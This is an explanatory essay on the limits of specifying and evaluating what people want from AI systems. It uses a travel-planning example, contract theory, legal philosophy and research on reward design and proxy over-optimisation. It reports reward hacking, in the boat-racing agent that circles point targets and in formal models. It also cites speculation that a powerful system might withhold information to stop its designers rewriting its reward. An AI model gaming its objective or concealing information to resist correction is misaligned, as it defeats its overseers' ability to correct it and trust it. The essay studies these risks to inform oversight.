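# Specifying what we want from AI and evaluating what it produces: the limits of each, and what only interaction can teach

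## What is the difference between specifying and evaluating?

People steer an AI system by describing what they want before it acts and by judging what it produces afterwards. For some tasks, such as adding two numbers, the person will accept exactly the answer that fits the request. For most other work, the outputs that fit the request are not exactly the ones the person will accept, as in the following invented case.

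Ruth asks an AI system to plan a week in Portugal for herself and her father. She lists five wishes: a total cost under €2,000, travel by train, quiet hotels, one day at the sea, and a vegetarian option at every dinner. The system returns a plan that meets all five, but Ruth turns it down because the days are too full, though her list didn't mention pace.

The list is a specification, a description of what the system should do or achieve, given before it acts. Ruth's refusal is an evaluation, a judgement of something the system has produced or done. Both are based on her standard, meaning whatever she actually judges a plan by, whether or not she can state it. The plan met the specification but not her standard, and she discovered this only by looking at the plan.

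Specifying and evaluating differ in what they refer to as well as in timing. Of all the week plans the system could produce, Ruth's five wishes pick out the ones that satisfy her list, including many she has never imagined, such as the overfull one. Her evaluation concerns a single plan. The specification therefore applies to every possible plan, but only through the features she thought to mention, while the evaluation can respond to anything she notices in the one plan but settles very little about the next. If she said only "no", for example, the system could not tell whether to drop the museums, the trains or the sea.

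The same mismatch appeared when Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked participants which email addresses a program should accept. Some participants wrote a short description of their rules and then judged sample addresses. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu, so the description was wrong, not just incomplete. In this task, GPT-4 predicted people's verdicts slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no description, though Li and colleagues say this may be noise.

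Law has a close parallel. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished laws whose content is set before people act from laws whose content is set afterwards. A speed limit fixes in advance what counts as too fast, whereas a duty to drive with reasonable care leaves that to a court. (Kaplow uses "standard" only for the second kind of law, which is narrower than its use here.) In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) notes that when a law's content is set is separate from how detailed it is. Likewise, a specification for AI can be one sentence or a hundred pages, and an evaluation can be one click or a long critique.

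### The forms each one takes

The most familiar specification is the prompt, the text in which a user asks for something. AI companies also publish long documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A reward function is a specification that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and training pushes the system to make that number large. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a grader (a person, a program or another model) uses to score outputs. Tests are also specifications, such as the small programs that check whether code does what it should.

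Evaluations are just as varied. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert covers many of them in a course lecture (*On "Preferences" and Preference Data*). A person can rate one answer from 1 to 5, or compare two. When Anthropic collected comparisons for its early Claude models, it used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forced people to lean one way. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, let people declare a tie. People can also give a thumbs up or down, choose one picture out of several, or write a critique. Outside these interfaces, people evaluate a draft when they edit it, accept it or throw it away. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 317 million judgements that people had made in the ordinary course of their work and reading, among them a conference's decisions to accept or reject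 papers, merged code changes and readers' votes on short stories.

Developers can train a system on either kind of material. To train it on a reward, engineers first write a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour. The system then attempts a task many times, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Maths problems with known answers suit this method because a program can score a matching answer 1 and any other answer 0.

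In training on human feedback, people compare outputs a system has already produced. Developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which is a reward function learned from people's judgements instead of written by hand. They then train the system to score well on the reward model. Developers use this method when no single answer is correct. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader may well prefer one but has no answer key to check it against.

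Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses "specify" more narrowly when he says, in a line O'Reilly quotes, that older software automates what you can specify and neural networks automate what you can verify. But in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, Karpathy also describes training as specifying an objective, such as a reward function, and searching for a network that does well on it. The two remarks are compatible because engineers write the steps for older software and the test of success for a neural network. Both the steps and the test are specifications in the sense used here, because they exist before the system acts.

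### Where the line blurs

A rubric is hard to classify because people write it in advance and use it to judge. Suppose Ruth writes a rubric for the next plan. The grader can check a limit of three appointments a day by counting, but has to decide almost entirely for themselves what "a comfortable pace" means, much as a court has to decide what "reasonable care" means. Both lines are specifications, but the vaguer one leaves most of the standard to be decided during evaluation.

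Specifications also influence judgements that look spontaneous. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, the people ranking its outputs worked from pages of guidance on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless. Lambert calls this guidance "the spec that actually shapes the labels". Developers can also create comparisons without any human judgement. They can ask a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, ask again without the lowercase condition, and record the lowercase answer as the preferred one. The resulting pair looks like a person's choice between two answers, but the preference reflects only the lowercase rule.

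Evaluations also often become specifications. "The days are too full" is Ruth's evaluation of the plan she has just read, and it becomes an instruction for the next attempt when she sends it back. A reward model similarly turns thousands of past evaluations into a fixed rule for scoring outputs that nobody has seen yet. The distinction still holds if we apply it to particular pieces of content. A piece of content is specification if someone settled it before the output existed, and evaluation if someone decided it by looking at the output.

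### Why pace was not on the list

Ruth's refusal is compatible with three different histories, and the refusal alone does not reveal which one is true.

Perhaps her father has a bad hip and rests every afternoon, and Ruth knows this but did not think to mention it. In that case, pace was an unstated requirement, something she wants and could say but has not said. One question ("does either of you need to take it slowly?") would have brought it out. People also leave such things out for reasons other than forgetfulness. In the formative study behind *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), participants made 332 requests for changes to a generated interface once researchers prompted them to consider changes. Some could say what they wanted but held back because they feared the request would alter parts of the screen they wished to keep.

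Perhaps Ruth has a tacit standard for what makes a day rushed, one she can apply to a case but cannot put into words. Four stops along one street seem fine to her, but two at opposite ends of Lisbon do not, unless the tram ride between them is pretty, so counting stops does not capture her standard. Asking her to explain it would get a poor answer. It works better to have her sort twenty sample days into good and bad, so that the system can try to learn the pattern.

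Some evidence suggests that judgements contain a pattern of this sort that words miss. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict the verdicts in their collection using rubrics in plain language, programs that check measurable features, and a model trained directly on the texts and verdicts. They estimate that programs and rubrics can express at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. They do not call the remainder tacit knowledge, because they have only ruled out rival explanations. Their data also describe what whole communities reward, so the figures do not apply directly to one traveller's taste.

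The remaining possibility is that Ruth had no view about pace. She has never travelled with her father as an adult, and she doesn't ask herself whether this trip is for seeing Portugal or for spending time with him until she sees a week of full days. Her standard was unformed, meaning that it was still taking shape as she met actual cases. Asking her beforehand would not have helped, and neither would analysing her past choices if none of them were relevant. She needs to see a full week and an empty one, as drafts or perhaps on the trip itself, to find out what she thinks of each.

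*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing in a writing task. An imagined user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the draft too neutral, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what kind, but the user has no answer. The user then finds a highly emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant. It takes several more turns before the user settles on wanting an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

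In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as the neckline and the material. Participants could answer straight away, ask for examples, or ask for a technical explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions straight away. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after receiving the examples they asked for, and in 75% after explanations. These results are limited because any written preference counted, the sample was small, and the purchases were imaginary. People put their preferences into words after seeing examples, which suggests that many of them had an unformed standard rather than a strictly tacit one. The requests for explanations suggest that some people also lacked facts. A shopper who has never heard of lyocell may have a settled standard for fabrics but not know how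 to apply it.

An assistant that treats every gap in a request as an unstated requirement will keep asking questions and miss preferences that general questions don't reveal. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel planning, uses a language model to play the user. The simulated user reveals some preferences whenever the assistant asks about them. It reveals others, which the benchmark calls "triggered", only when the assistant mentions the relevant feature. For example, a runner may first hear of carbon-fibre plates when the assistant mentions a shoe that has one. In the shopping tasks, the assistants scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on firm preferences that a question could recover, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on triggered ones. The gap was narrower in travel planning, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 0.88 and 0.65. All the models tested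 date from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark's own rules make triggered preferences immune to general questions, so the scores measure how well assistants handle such preferences, not how common they are among people.

It is harder to tell a tacit standard from an unformed one than to tell either from an unstated requirement. Whether her standard is tacit or unformed, Ruth answers a question with "I'm not sure" and then reacts firmly to a draft. Researchers interpret this behaviour differently. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) discusses why consumers in 2006 could not have asked for a touchscreen phone, and treats them as already having the preference but lacking the words for it. *DimSteer* (2026), which presents qualities of a text such as warmth and directness as visible controls, draws instead on the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people often form their preferences from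 the options in front of them. Kim and colleagues assume for their training method that users start with some leaning, but concede that some may not.

A rough way to test whether Ruth's standard is tacit or unformed is to show her the same ten sample days twice, a week apart, with many other plans in between. If it is tacit, her verdicts should mostly agree, because she applied the same standard both times. If it is unformed, her early verdicts are likely to shift as she sees more plans. This shift is called criteria drift when grading the outputs causes it. Her verdicts may also depend on which plan she saw first, in which case the system's choice of a first draft has some influence on what she ends up wanting.

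## Why can we not write down everything we want?

Ruth could respond to the overfull plan by writing a longer list that covers pace and anything else she now thinks of. The next plan might put her father in a quiet hotel with four flights of stairs, and she would have to add to the list again. Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) and tries to settle in advance what the agent should do and earn.

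Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and people rarely if ever manage to write one. When two people agree on a price of $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday, neither means to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, but the contract doesn't state these exceptions. A reward function likewise has to give the right number to every state and action, including those its designer never considered. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

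### Where the gaps come from

Many gaps in a specification exist because nobody thought of the situation. Suppose engineers train a robot to carry boxes across an empty room and reward it for each box. If a vase is later placed in its path, the robot will ignore it, because the reward function gives the vase no weight. Economists attribute such gaps to bounded rationality, which is people's limited ability to foresee situations and work out the best action in each.

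People leave other gaps to save effort. The parties to a contract could work through more unlikely cases, but this takes time and adds to lawyers' fees, and a more complex contract gives them more to dispute and a court more to get wrong. A designer who stops looking for contingencies makes the same calculation, as does Ruth if she writes nothing about train strikes and plans to deal with one only if it happens.

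Some things matter to the parties but can't go into an enforceable contract, because a court could not observe or verify them or because nobody can describe them unambiguously. Similarly, engineers do not know how to implement some rewards in AI. They can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward it for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that this limit led researchers to develop methods for learning the reward from human behaviour or feedback. Ruth's sense of a rushed day, if it is tacit, is also hard to specify.

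Where only part of a job is measurable, it can be better to leave the measurable part out as well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. (A theorem on incomplete objectives makes a related danger precise for AI systems.)

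People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. The parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate, or to let a court with better information decide. Similarly, AI designers may release a system with a first reward function that they intend to revise. The drawback is that the system acts on the unfinished version in the meantime.

The comparison is weakest for gaps that come from bargaining. A seller may keep quiet about a missing clause because raising it would reveal something that lowers the price, whereas a designer doesn't negotiate a reward function with the system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a powerful future system might withhold information to keep its designer from rewriting its reward. The other reasons for gaps depend on the person drafting, so they apply whether the agent is a worker or a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude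 that faulty reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

### How people manage with incomplete contracts

A person hired to carry boxes would walk around a vase in her path, even if her contract paid her only per box. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by the contract's implied terms, which are obligations that come from law and custom instead of the text. The worker knows that if she broke the vase, she could lose money, her job or her reputation, and that she would probably feel ashamed. The employer can therefore leave vases out of the contract and still expect her to avoid them. Implied terms also protect the worker. If the employer locks her out of the building, nobody will expect her to finish the job.

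A community's norms are as hard to write down as a complete contract, so engineers can't solve the problem by copying them into the system. How the system should treat the vase varies too much with the circumstances. The boxes might hold medical equipment for trauma patients, and nobody would care about a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients themselves might believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that can predict what a particular community would condemn in a given situation, and that count that condemnation against an action. They distinguish this from learning an individual's preferences, because a norm belongs to a group.

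Language models have since acquired some of this ability by training on large amounts of human writing. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Hadfield co-wrote, accepts that models absorb many signals about norms this way, but argues that developers have paid too little attention to rules that depend on context. Its example is a model that suggests an evening in a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol.

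Shared norms can fill gaps in our instructions only where a community has a view. By custom, a travel agent should not book Ruth a hotel that has closed down, and should probably mention that a museum shuts on Mondays. But no court or custom determines how many sights a day suit her and her father.

### Ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim

Most of the reasons so far concern what the drafter knows, has the resources to specify, or can put into words. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart identified another reason, which concerns what the drafter wants, in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

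Hart imagines a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. The rule clearly covers cars, buses and motorcycles. Bicycles and roller skates are doubtful because they share some features with the clear cases but lack others. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges of general words "open texture". Rules of interpretation can reduce it but can't remove it, because they use general words too.

Lon Fuller, who debated the example with Hart in 1958, went further. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), he held that the language of a rule could never determine an outcome by itself. His counterexample was a military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Hart's milder view, that the rule is unclear in some cases, is enough to rule out a complete specification.

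Hart then argues that language is only part of the difficulty. People who make rules in advance also suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Ignorance of fact means they can't know every combination of circumstances the future will bring. To explain indeterminacy of aim, Hart imagines an electric toy car in the park. The people who made the rule had decided that peace and quiet mattered more than letting cars in. They had never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children in toy cars, so they had no aim on that question. When the toy car arrives, someone has to choose between the two interests, and the choice makes the aim more definite.

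Better forecasting would not remove the indeterminacy of aim, even though Hart says that the inability to anticipate "brings with it" that indeterminacy. Suppose someone had told the rule-makers beforehand that electric toy cars were coming, how loud they would be and how many children would bring them. The rule-makers could have decided earlier how much quiet to give up for the children, but those facts would not have settled the question. On Hart's own account, people settle it by choosing between competing interests.

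Ruth is in the same position if she hasn't yet formed her standard. She could not learn what the trip is for from a full timetable of Portuguese trains. She might learn it from a forecast of her eventual choice, but whether a system could produce one is a question about prediction rather than about writing a specification.

A choice left until later can still be reasoned. *H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay* (2013) analyses a 1956 paper in which Hart described discretion as reasoned and constrained decision-making, between arbitrary choice and mechanically applying a rule. Legislatures rely on this kind of discretion when they require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leave a specialised body to work out what is fair after studying the industry. Hart argues that if the legislature fixed every detail itself, it would settle future cases "in the dark" and include some that it would have wanted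 to exclude.

### What language models do with unstated requirements

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when developers leave requirements out of a prompt. They tested this on giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task, they gathered 20 plausible requirements from published prompts and a language model's suggestions, and kept only those that at least one of three human annotators had picked as important. For example, travel advice should mention visa rules and warn of weather that might disrupt an activity.

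Each prompt in the main comparison stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, and the selection rotated so that each requirement appeared in half the prompts. Short programs or a language model checked every output against all 20. A person reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts and agreed with 95.6% on average. The tested models were GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from Meta.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply in certain situations, such as the weather warning. Yang and colleagues think format requirements do well because they are nearly universal, so developers have already trained models to follow them. This fits the idea of implied terms, since the models filled the gaps that most users would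 want filled the same way.

Developers weren't good at judging which requirements they needed to state. The models met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts without being told to, so many of those instructions may have been unnecessary. Conditional requirements made up only 14.3% of the requirements in published prompts, compared with 40% of the whole collection.

Conditional requirements are also hard to discover by looking at outputs. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many outputs a developer must read. Suppose a requirement is relevant to 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time when it is relevant, and the developer notices every violation. Each output has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance of revealing the requirement, so the chance of missing it in n outputs is 0.9ⁿ. The developer must read 29 outputs to bring that chance below 5%, or 59 if they notice only half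 of the violations. The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. The developer would also have to repeat the reading whenever the prompt or the model changed.

A model may meet an unstated requirement by default in one version and miss it in the next. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Accuracy on unstated requirements fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. After one minor update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to make product descriptions easy to skim. A developer who relied on that behavior would have had no warning, because the prompt had not changed.

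Models follow each requirement less reliably when the prompt states many of them. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted. For instance, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made models less likely to describe how the code handles errors. The models also missed requirements that had no obvious conflict with the rest of the list.

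These losses are relative to stating each requirement alone, so they do not show that leaving requirements unstated is better. In two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models met 78.5% of requirements when a prompt stated 19 of them and 59.5% of unstated ones, though the two figures come from different sets of prompts. It seems better to state requirements selectively. When Yang and colleagues used an automatic search to decide which requirements to state, Llama met 3.8% more of the full set on average with prompts a little over half as long. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, and the other two tasks barely improved.

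How often models meet unstated requirements depends on the task, and in health advice and lesson planning the figure was 25.1% rather than 41.1%. The researchers looked for requirements that many people would share, so a model would probably do worse with one traveller's private tastes. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may guess more. o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, already met more unstated requirements than Llama. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model that Yang and colleagues added, showed the same overall pattern. Better guessing would not by itself protect developers from problems with updates, because a newer model can also behave differently without behaving better.

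### Experts also write faulty reward functions

The requirements in these prompts were at least in ordinary language. Reward functions are made of numbers, and specialists get them wrong even in a very small world. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 experts to train an agent that lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should stay fed as much of the time as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

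Fifty-three percent of the experts wrote reward functions that failed to encode the task, meaning that the behaviour that scored best differed markedly from what they intended. Booth and colleagues trace many of the mistakes to a misunderstanding of how the training algorithm uses the scores. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it seemed, but the algorithm adds up the scores over time.

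Suppose a designer scores being fed at 1, being hungry but not thirsty at 0.9, and being both hungry and thirsty at −1. The ranking is sensible, but the best policy under these scores is never to eat. An agent that goes back and forth between food and water spends several steps of each trip both hungry and thirsty, and earns at most about 0.6 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.7.

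Neither of Hart's handicaps explains these errors. The experts knew the rules of the grid, and the researchers had told them how they would measure success. A correct reward function could be written in one line, giving 1 for each step on which the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. Systems can be slow to learn from such simple rewards, so designers often add intermediate rewards by trial and error. In a survey of 24 experts by the same researchers, 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. The adjustments can also fit one training method too closely. In the grid study, 68% of the experts wrote reward functions that were overfit to their chosen algorithm or its settings. In the 2025 talk *On Specification Data*, Booth summed up the evidence as showing that experts are bad at writing reward functions. The grid study supports that conclusion for rewards that experts also design to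 speed up learning, but it does not show that the task was too complicated to specify.

### When a short specification is enough

Some useful things can be specified in a page or two. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent, a program that writes or changes code to carry out a task described in plain language. The specification covers the commands the program accepts, how it should handle errors and long conversations, and the cycle in which it calls tools and reads the results. Monperrus gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, and told it to implement the specification in a single Python file. The result worked without manual edits. He then gave the new agent the same specification and instruction, and it wrote another working version of itself. Monperrus checked both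 programs against the specification by hand.

Monperrus concludes that the specification is what developers should maintain, since a capable model can regenerate the code whenever someone needs it. His experiment supports this for a small, familiar kind of program. He says that earlier or smaller models fail at the task, and he leaves open whether the method scales to specifications of 10,000 words or more. He checked the programs against the specification, the same test that Ruth's overfull plan passed.

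The specification could be so short partly because the model already knew a lot about Python and command-line programs, much as the box carrier already knew about vases. It also helps that many of the details are conventions. Users don't much care what a command-line option is called, but they need the name to stay the same, just as drivers need everyone to keep to the same side of the road. Hart uses the road example to explain where fixed rules work well. They also suit acts such as killing, where very few circumstances would change people's verdict. Similarly, "under €2,000" works on Ruth's list if almost nothing would persuade her to spend more, but "no more than three sights a day" works badly if her verdict depends on more than the number of sights.

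Monperrus suggests testing a specification by giving it to two engineers, or to two independent language models, and checking whether their programs behave the same way from the outside, for example in the commands they accept and the format of their output. Where they differ, the specification is ambiguous. He offers this as a rule of thumb and does not report trying it. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because two builders with similar habits can fill a gap in the same unwanted way. For example, two planners working from Ruth's list might choose different museums, which she may not mind, but both make the unwanted choice to fill every day.

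## What does an omission cost, and does revising the objective repair it?

An overfull plan does Ruth very little harm, because she reads it and turns it down before anyone travels. An omission can do far more harm when a system keeps acting on an incomplete objective, because it can sacrifice more and more of whatever the objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this mathematically to find out when the loss has a limit and whether a person can avoid it by revising the objective.

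### What happens under a fixed objective

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, so a state s is a list of L numbers. Her utility U(s) measures how good the state is for her and increases with every attribute. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

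The person can change the world only through an AI system, and she can't list everything she cares about, so she gives the system a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes. The system changes the state gradually, within the resource limit, to maximize the proxy. Her utility affects what the system does only through that proxy.

By Theorem 1, if the state settles at s*, every unmentioned attribute k ends at its floor (s*ₖ = bₖ). If one were above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, shift the freed resources to a mentioned attribute and score higher, so the state would not have settled.

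Some floors are tolerable, so this result alone doesn't imply a disaster. Theorem 2 gives two conditions for an unlimited loss. The first is that for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u, {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}, is compact, which here means that it includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The second is that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. Then, for any u, however low, the system eventually pushes utility down to u or lower, whichever attributes the proxy mentions.

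In the proof, compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least u. From that state, the system can still raise the score by lowering an unmentioned attribute a little and raising a mentioned one. The highest-scoring states therefore all have utility below u, and a system that keeps raising the proxy ends up among them.

Both conditions matter. If the floor is high, the system reaches it before utility falls to u. If the set isn't compact, the system may trade forever without doing harm. Suppose utility is the sum of two attributes and can't exceed 10. The system can raise one attribute without end by lowering the other by the same amount, and utility stays at 10. Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less utility or uses more resources, so trades that help at first become harmful.

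Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a platform that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Because well-being is very hard to measure, the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

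Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and nothing can fall below zero. If the system raises the mentioned pair together and lowers the unmentioned pair together, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
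| 6.4 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, so designers who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. Utility peaks when all four attributes are at 5, then falls below its starting level. The trade-off is worst in the last step, where the proxy gains about 0.1 and utility loses nearly 2. Raising a proxy past the point where this serves the real goal is called over-optimisation.

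The floor of zero limits the loss here. For the loss to be unlimited, an unmentioned attribute would have to keep freeing resources as it fell far below zero. That can't happen in this example, which uses squares, because a negative number has a positive square.

### When the loss is smaller, and when more detail helps

Not every imperfect objective leads to a fall in utility. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often such falls occur in small simulated worlds such as grids and decision trees. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They trained agents on proxies that mixed the true reward with an unrelated random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they increased the pressure to optimise the proxy. These proxies gave wrong scores rather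 than leaving attributes out, so we can't infer from this figure how often omissions do harm.

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward starts to fall. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on how far the proxy differs from the true reward, not what is wrong with the proxy. Training stops when the proxy improves too little relative to how much behaviour is changing, as in the last row of the table. The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the proxy's error, the guarantee no longer holds.

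How extreme the proxy's errors can get also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises a result about selecting for ever higher proxy scores. If huge errors are rare compared with very good outcomes, the highest scores still go to good outcomes. As huge errors become more common, selecting for the score becomes useless and then harmful.

Theorem 1 also assumes a system that responds only to the proxy. This is too pessimistic for language models, which have already absorbed a good deal about what people want. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model a system that gives weight λ to its evaluation and weight 1 − λ to what the person values. They prove that it still puts too little effort into qualities that nobody evaluates, but it need not abandon them. With λ at one half, the recommender would settle at about 6.3 for the mentioned attributes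 and 3.2 for the others. Utility would fall much less, to 19.0 instead of 14.1.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information designers would have to put into an objective at the start to avoid catastrophe, if the objective scores outcomes and stays fixed while a very capable system pursues it. They define a catastrophe as a result worse than some threshold that even an untrained system would reach by acting more or less at random. To avoid one, the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's preferences, where D grows as safe outcomes become rarer and p is the highest chance that a capable system has of bringing about any particular outcome.

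D is divided by p because an objective that picks out one safe outcome is little use if the system can't reach that outcome. The objective must also rank many alternatives correctly. Suppose D is 2.3 bits and p is one in a trillion, both invented values. The objective would then need 2.3 trillion bits, or about 290 gigabytes, of information about preferences alone.

This bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences are much more regular, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most of them. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the requirement can stay enormous, but they treat the groups as unrelated. The result explains why patching one failure at a time may never be enough, but it is less convincing as an estimate of how much a designer must write.

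They also prove that a modest objective can be useful if the designer limits how hard the system optimises it. This limit sacrifices some of what a more capable system could achieve. As an alternative, they suggest updating the objective continually, but leave open when that would prevent a catastrophe.

### How revision can work

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give some conditions under which updating the proxy does help, at least against omissions. In the interactive version of their model, the person looks at the state at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off each time.

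Reviews alone guarantee nothing, because in the worst case the system destroys a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first review. Proposition 3 is that the person's best protection against such a system is to switch it off at once, which leaves her with no gain.

They therefore also assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. It may reduce diversity only as far as revenue or engagement requires. Formally, no other possible state may give at least as high a proxy score while changing no attribute more, and at least one attribute less, than the system does.

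The person also needs to know which attributes to mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility she gains from a little more of the attribute, divided by the resources it takes. In the recommender, one more point of any attribute adds 1 to utility and roughly 2sᵢ to the total of squares, so the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ).

Theorem 3 applies when she mentions the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and all the others have strictly lower sensitivities. The proxy is her own utility function with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their present values. For states close enough to the present one, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises her utility, because the system is moving resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more.

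At the start of the example, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 1/6, or about 0.17, compared with about 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is a good one for now. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and no trade between attributes can help, so the designers should switch the system off. If they notice only when revenue and engagement have reached 6.4, the sensitivities have swapped, and the proxy should mention diversity and well-being instead. This will bring the system back towards 5.

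To do this, the designers only need to know what matters most in the present state, taking into account what they would have to give up for it. They don't need a formula that is right for every possible state. Similarly, when Ruth looks at her overfull plan, she only has to recognise that a free afternoon is now worth more to her than a third museum. She doesn't have to decide how she would weigh sights against rest in every week she might spend in Portugal. She does need to know that the free afternoon will replace a museum and not the day at the sea.

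Reviews must also be frequent enough. By Proposition 4, improvement continues as long as the system can't leave the region where the current proxy works before the next review. Suppose revenue and engagement each rise by half a point a week. Designers who check after four weeks find everything at 5, but if they first check after eight weeks, they find revenue and engagement at 7, diversity and well-being at 1, and utility down to 16.

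Interaction of this kind can stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose the four attributes are at 4, 4, 4 and 7.2, with a utility of 19.2. The three at 4 tie for the highest sensitivity, but the designers can mention only two attributes. If they mention two of the three, the system may take resources from the third, which is just as valuable, instead of from the one at 7.2.

Another safeguard is to make the system leave all unmentioned attributes as they are. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain (Proposition 2), but in the original example the system could achieve almost nothing, because diversity and well-being already take up most of the resources. Combining this safeguard with regular reviews works better. At each review, the designers mention only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest fixed. From 4, 4, 4 and 7.2, the first such step brings one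 of the 4s and the 7.2 to about 5.8 each and raises utility to 19.7. Repeating these steps leads to the best possible state (Proposition 5). This solution is demanding because engineers don't know how to make a system leave a large, unlisted set of attributes alone.

### What the person has to see and control

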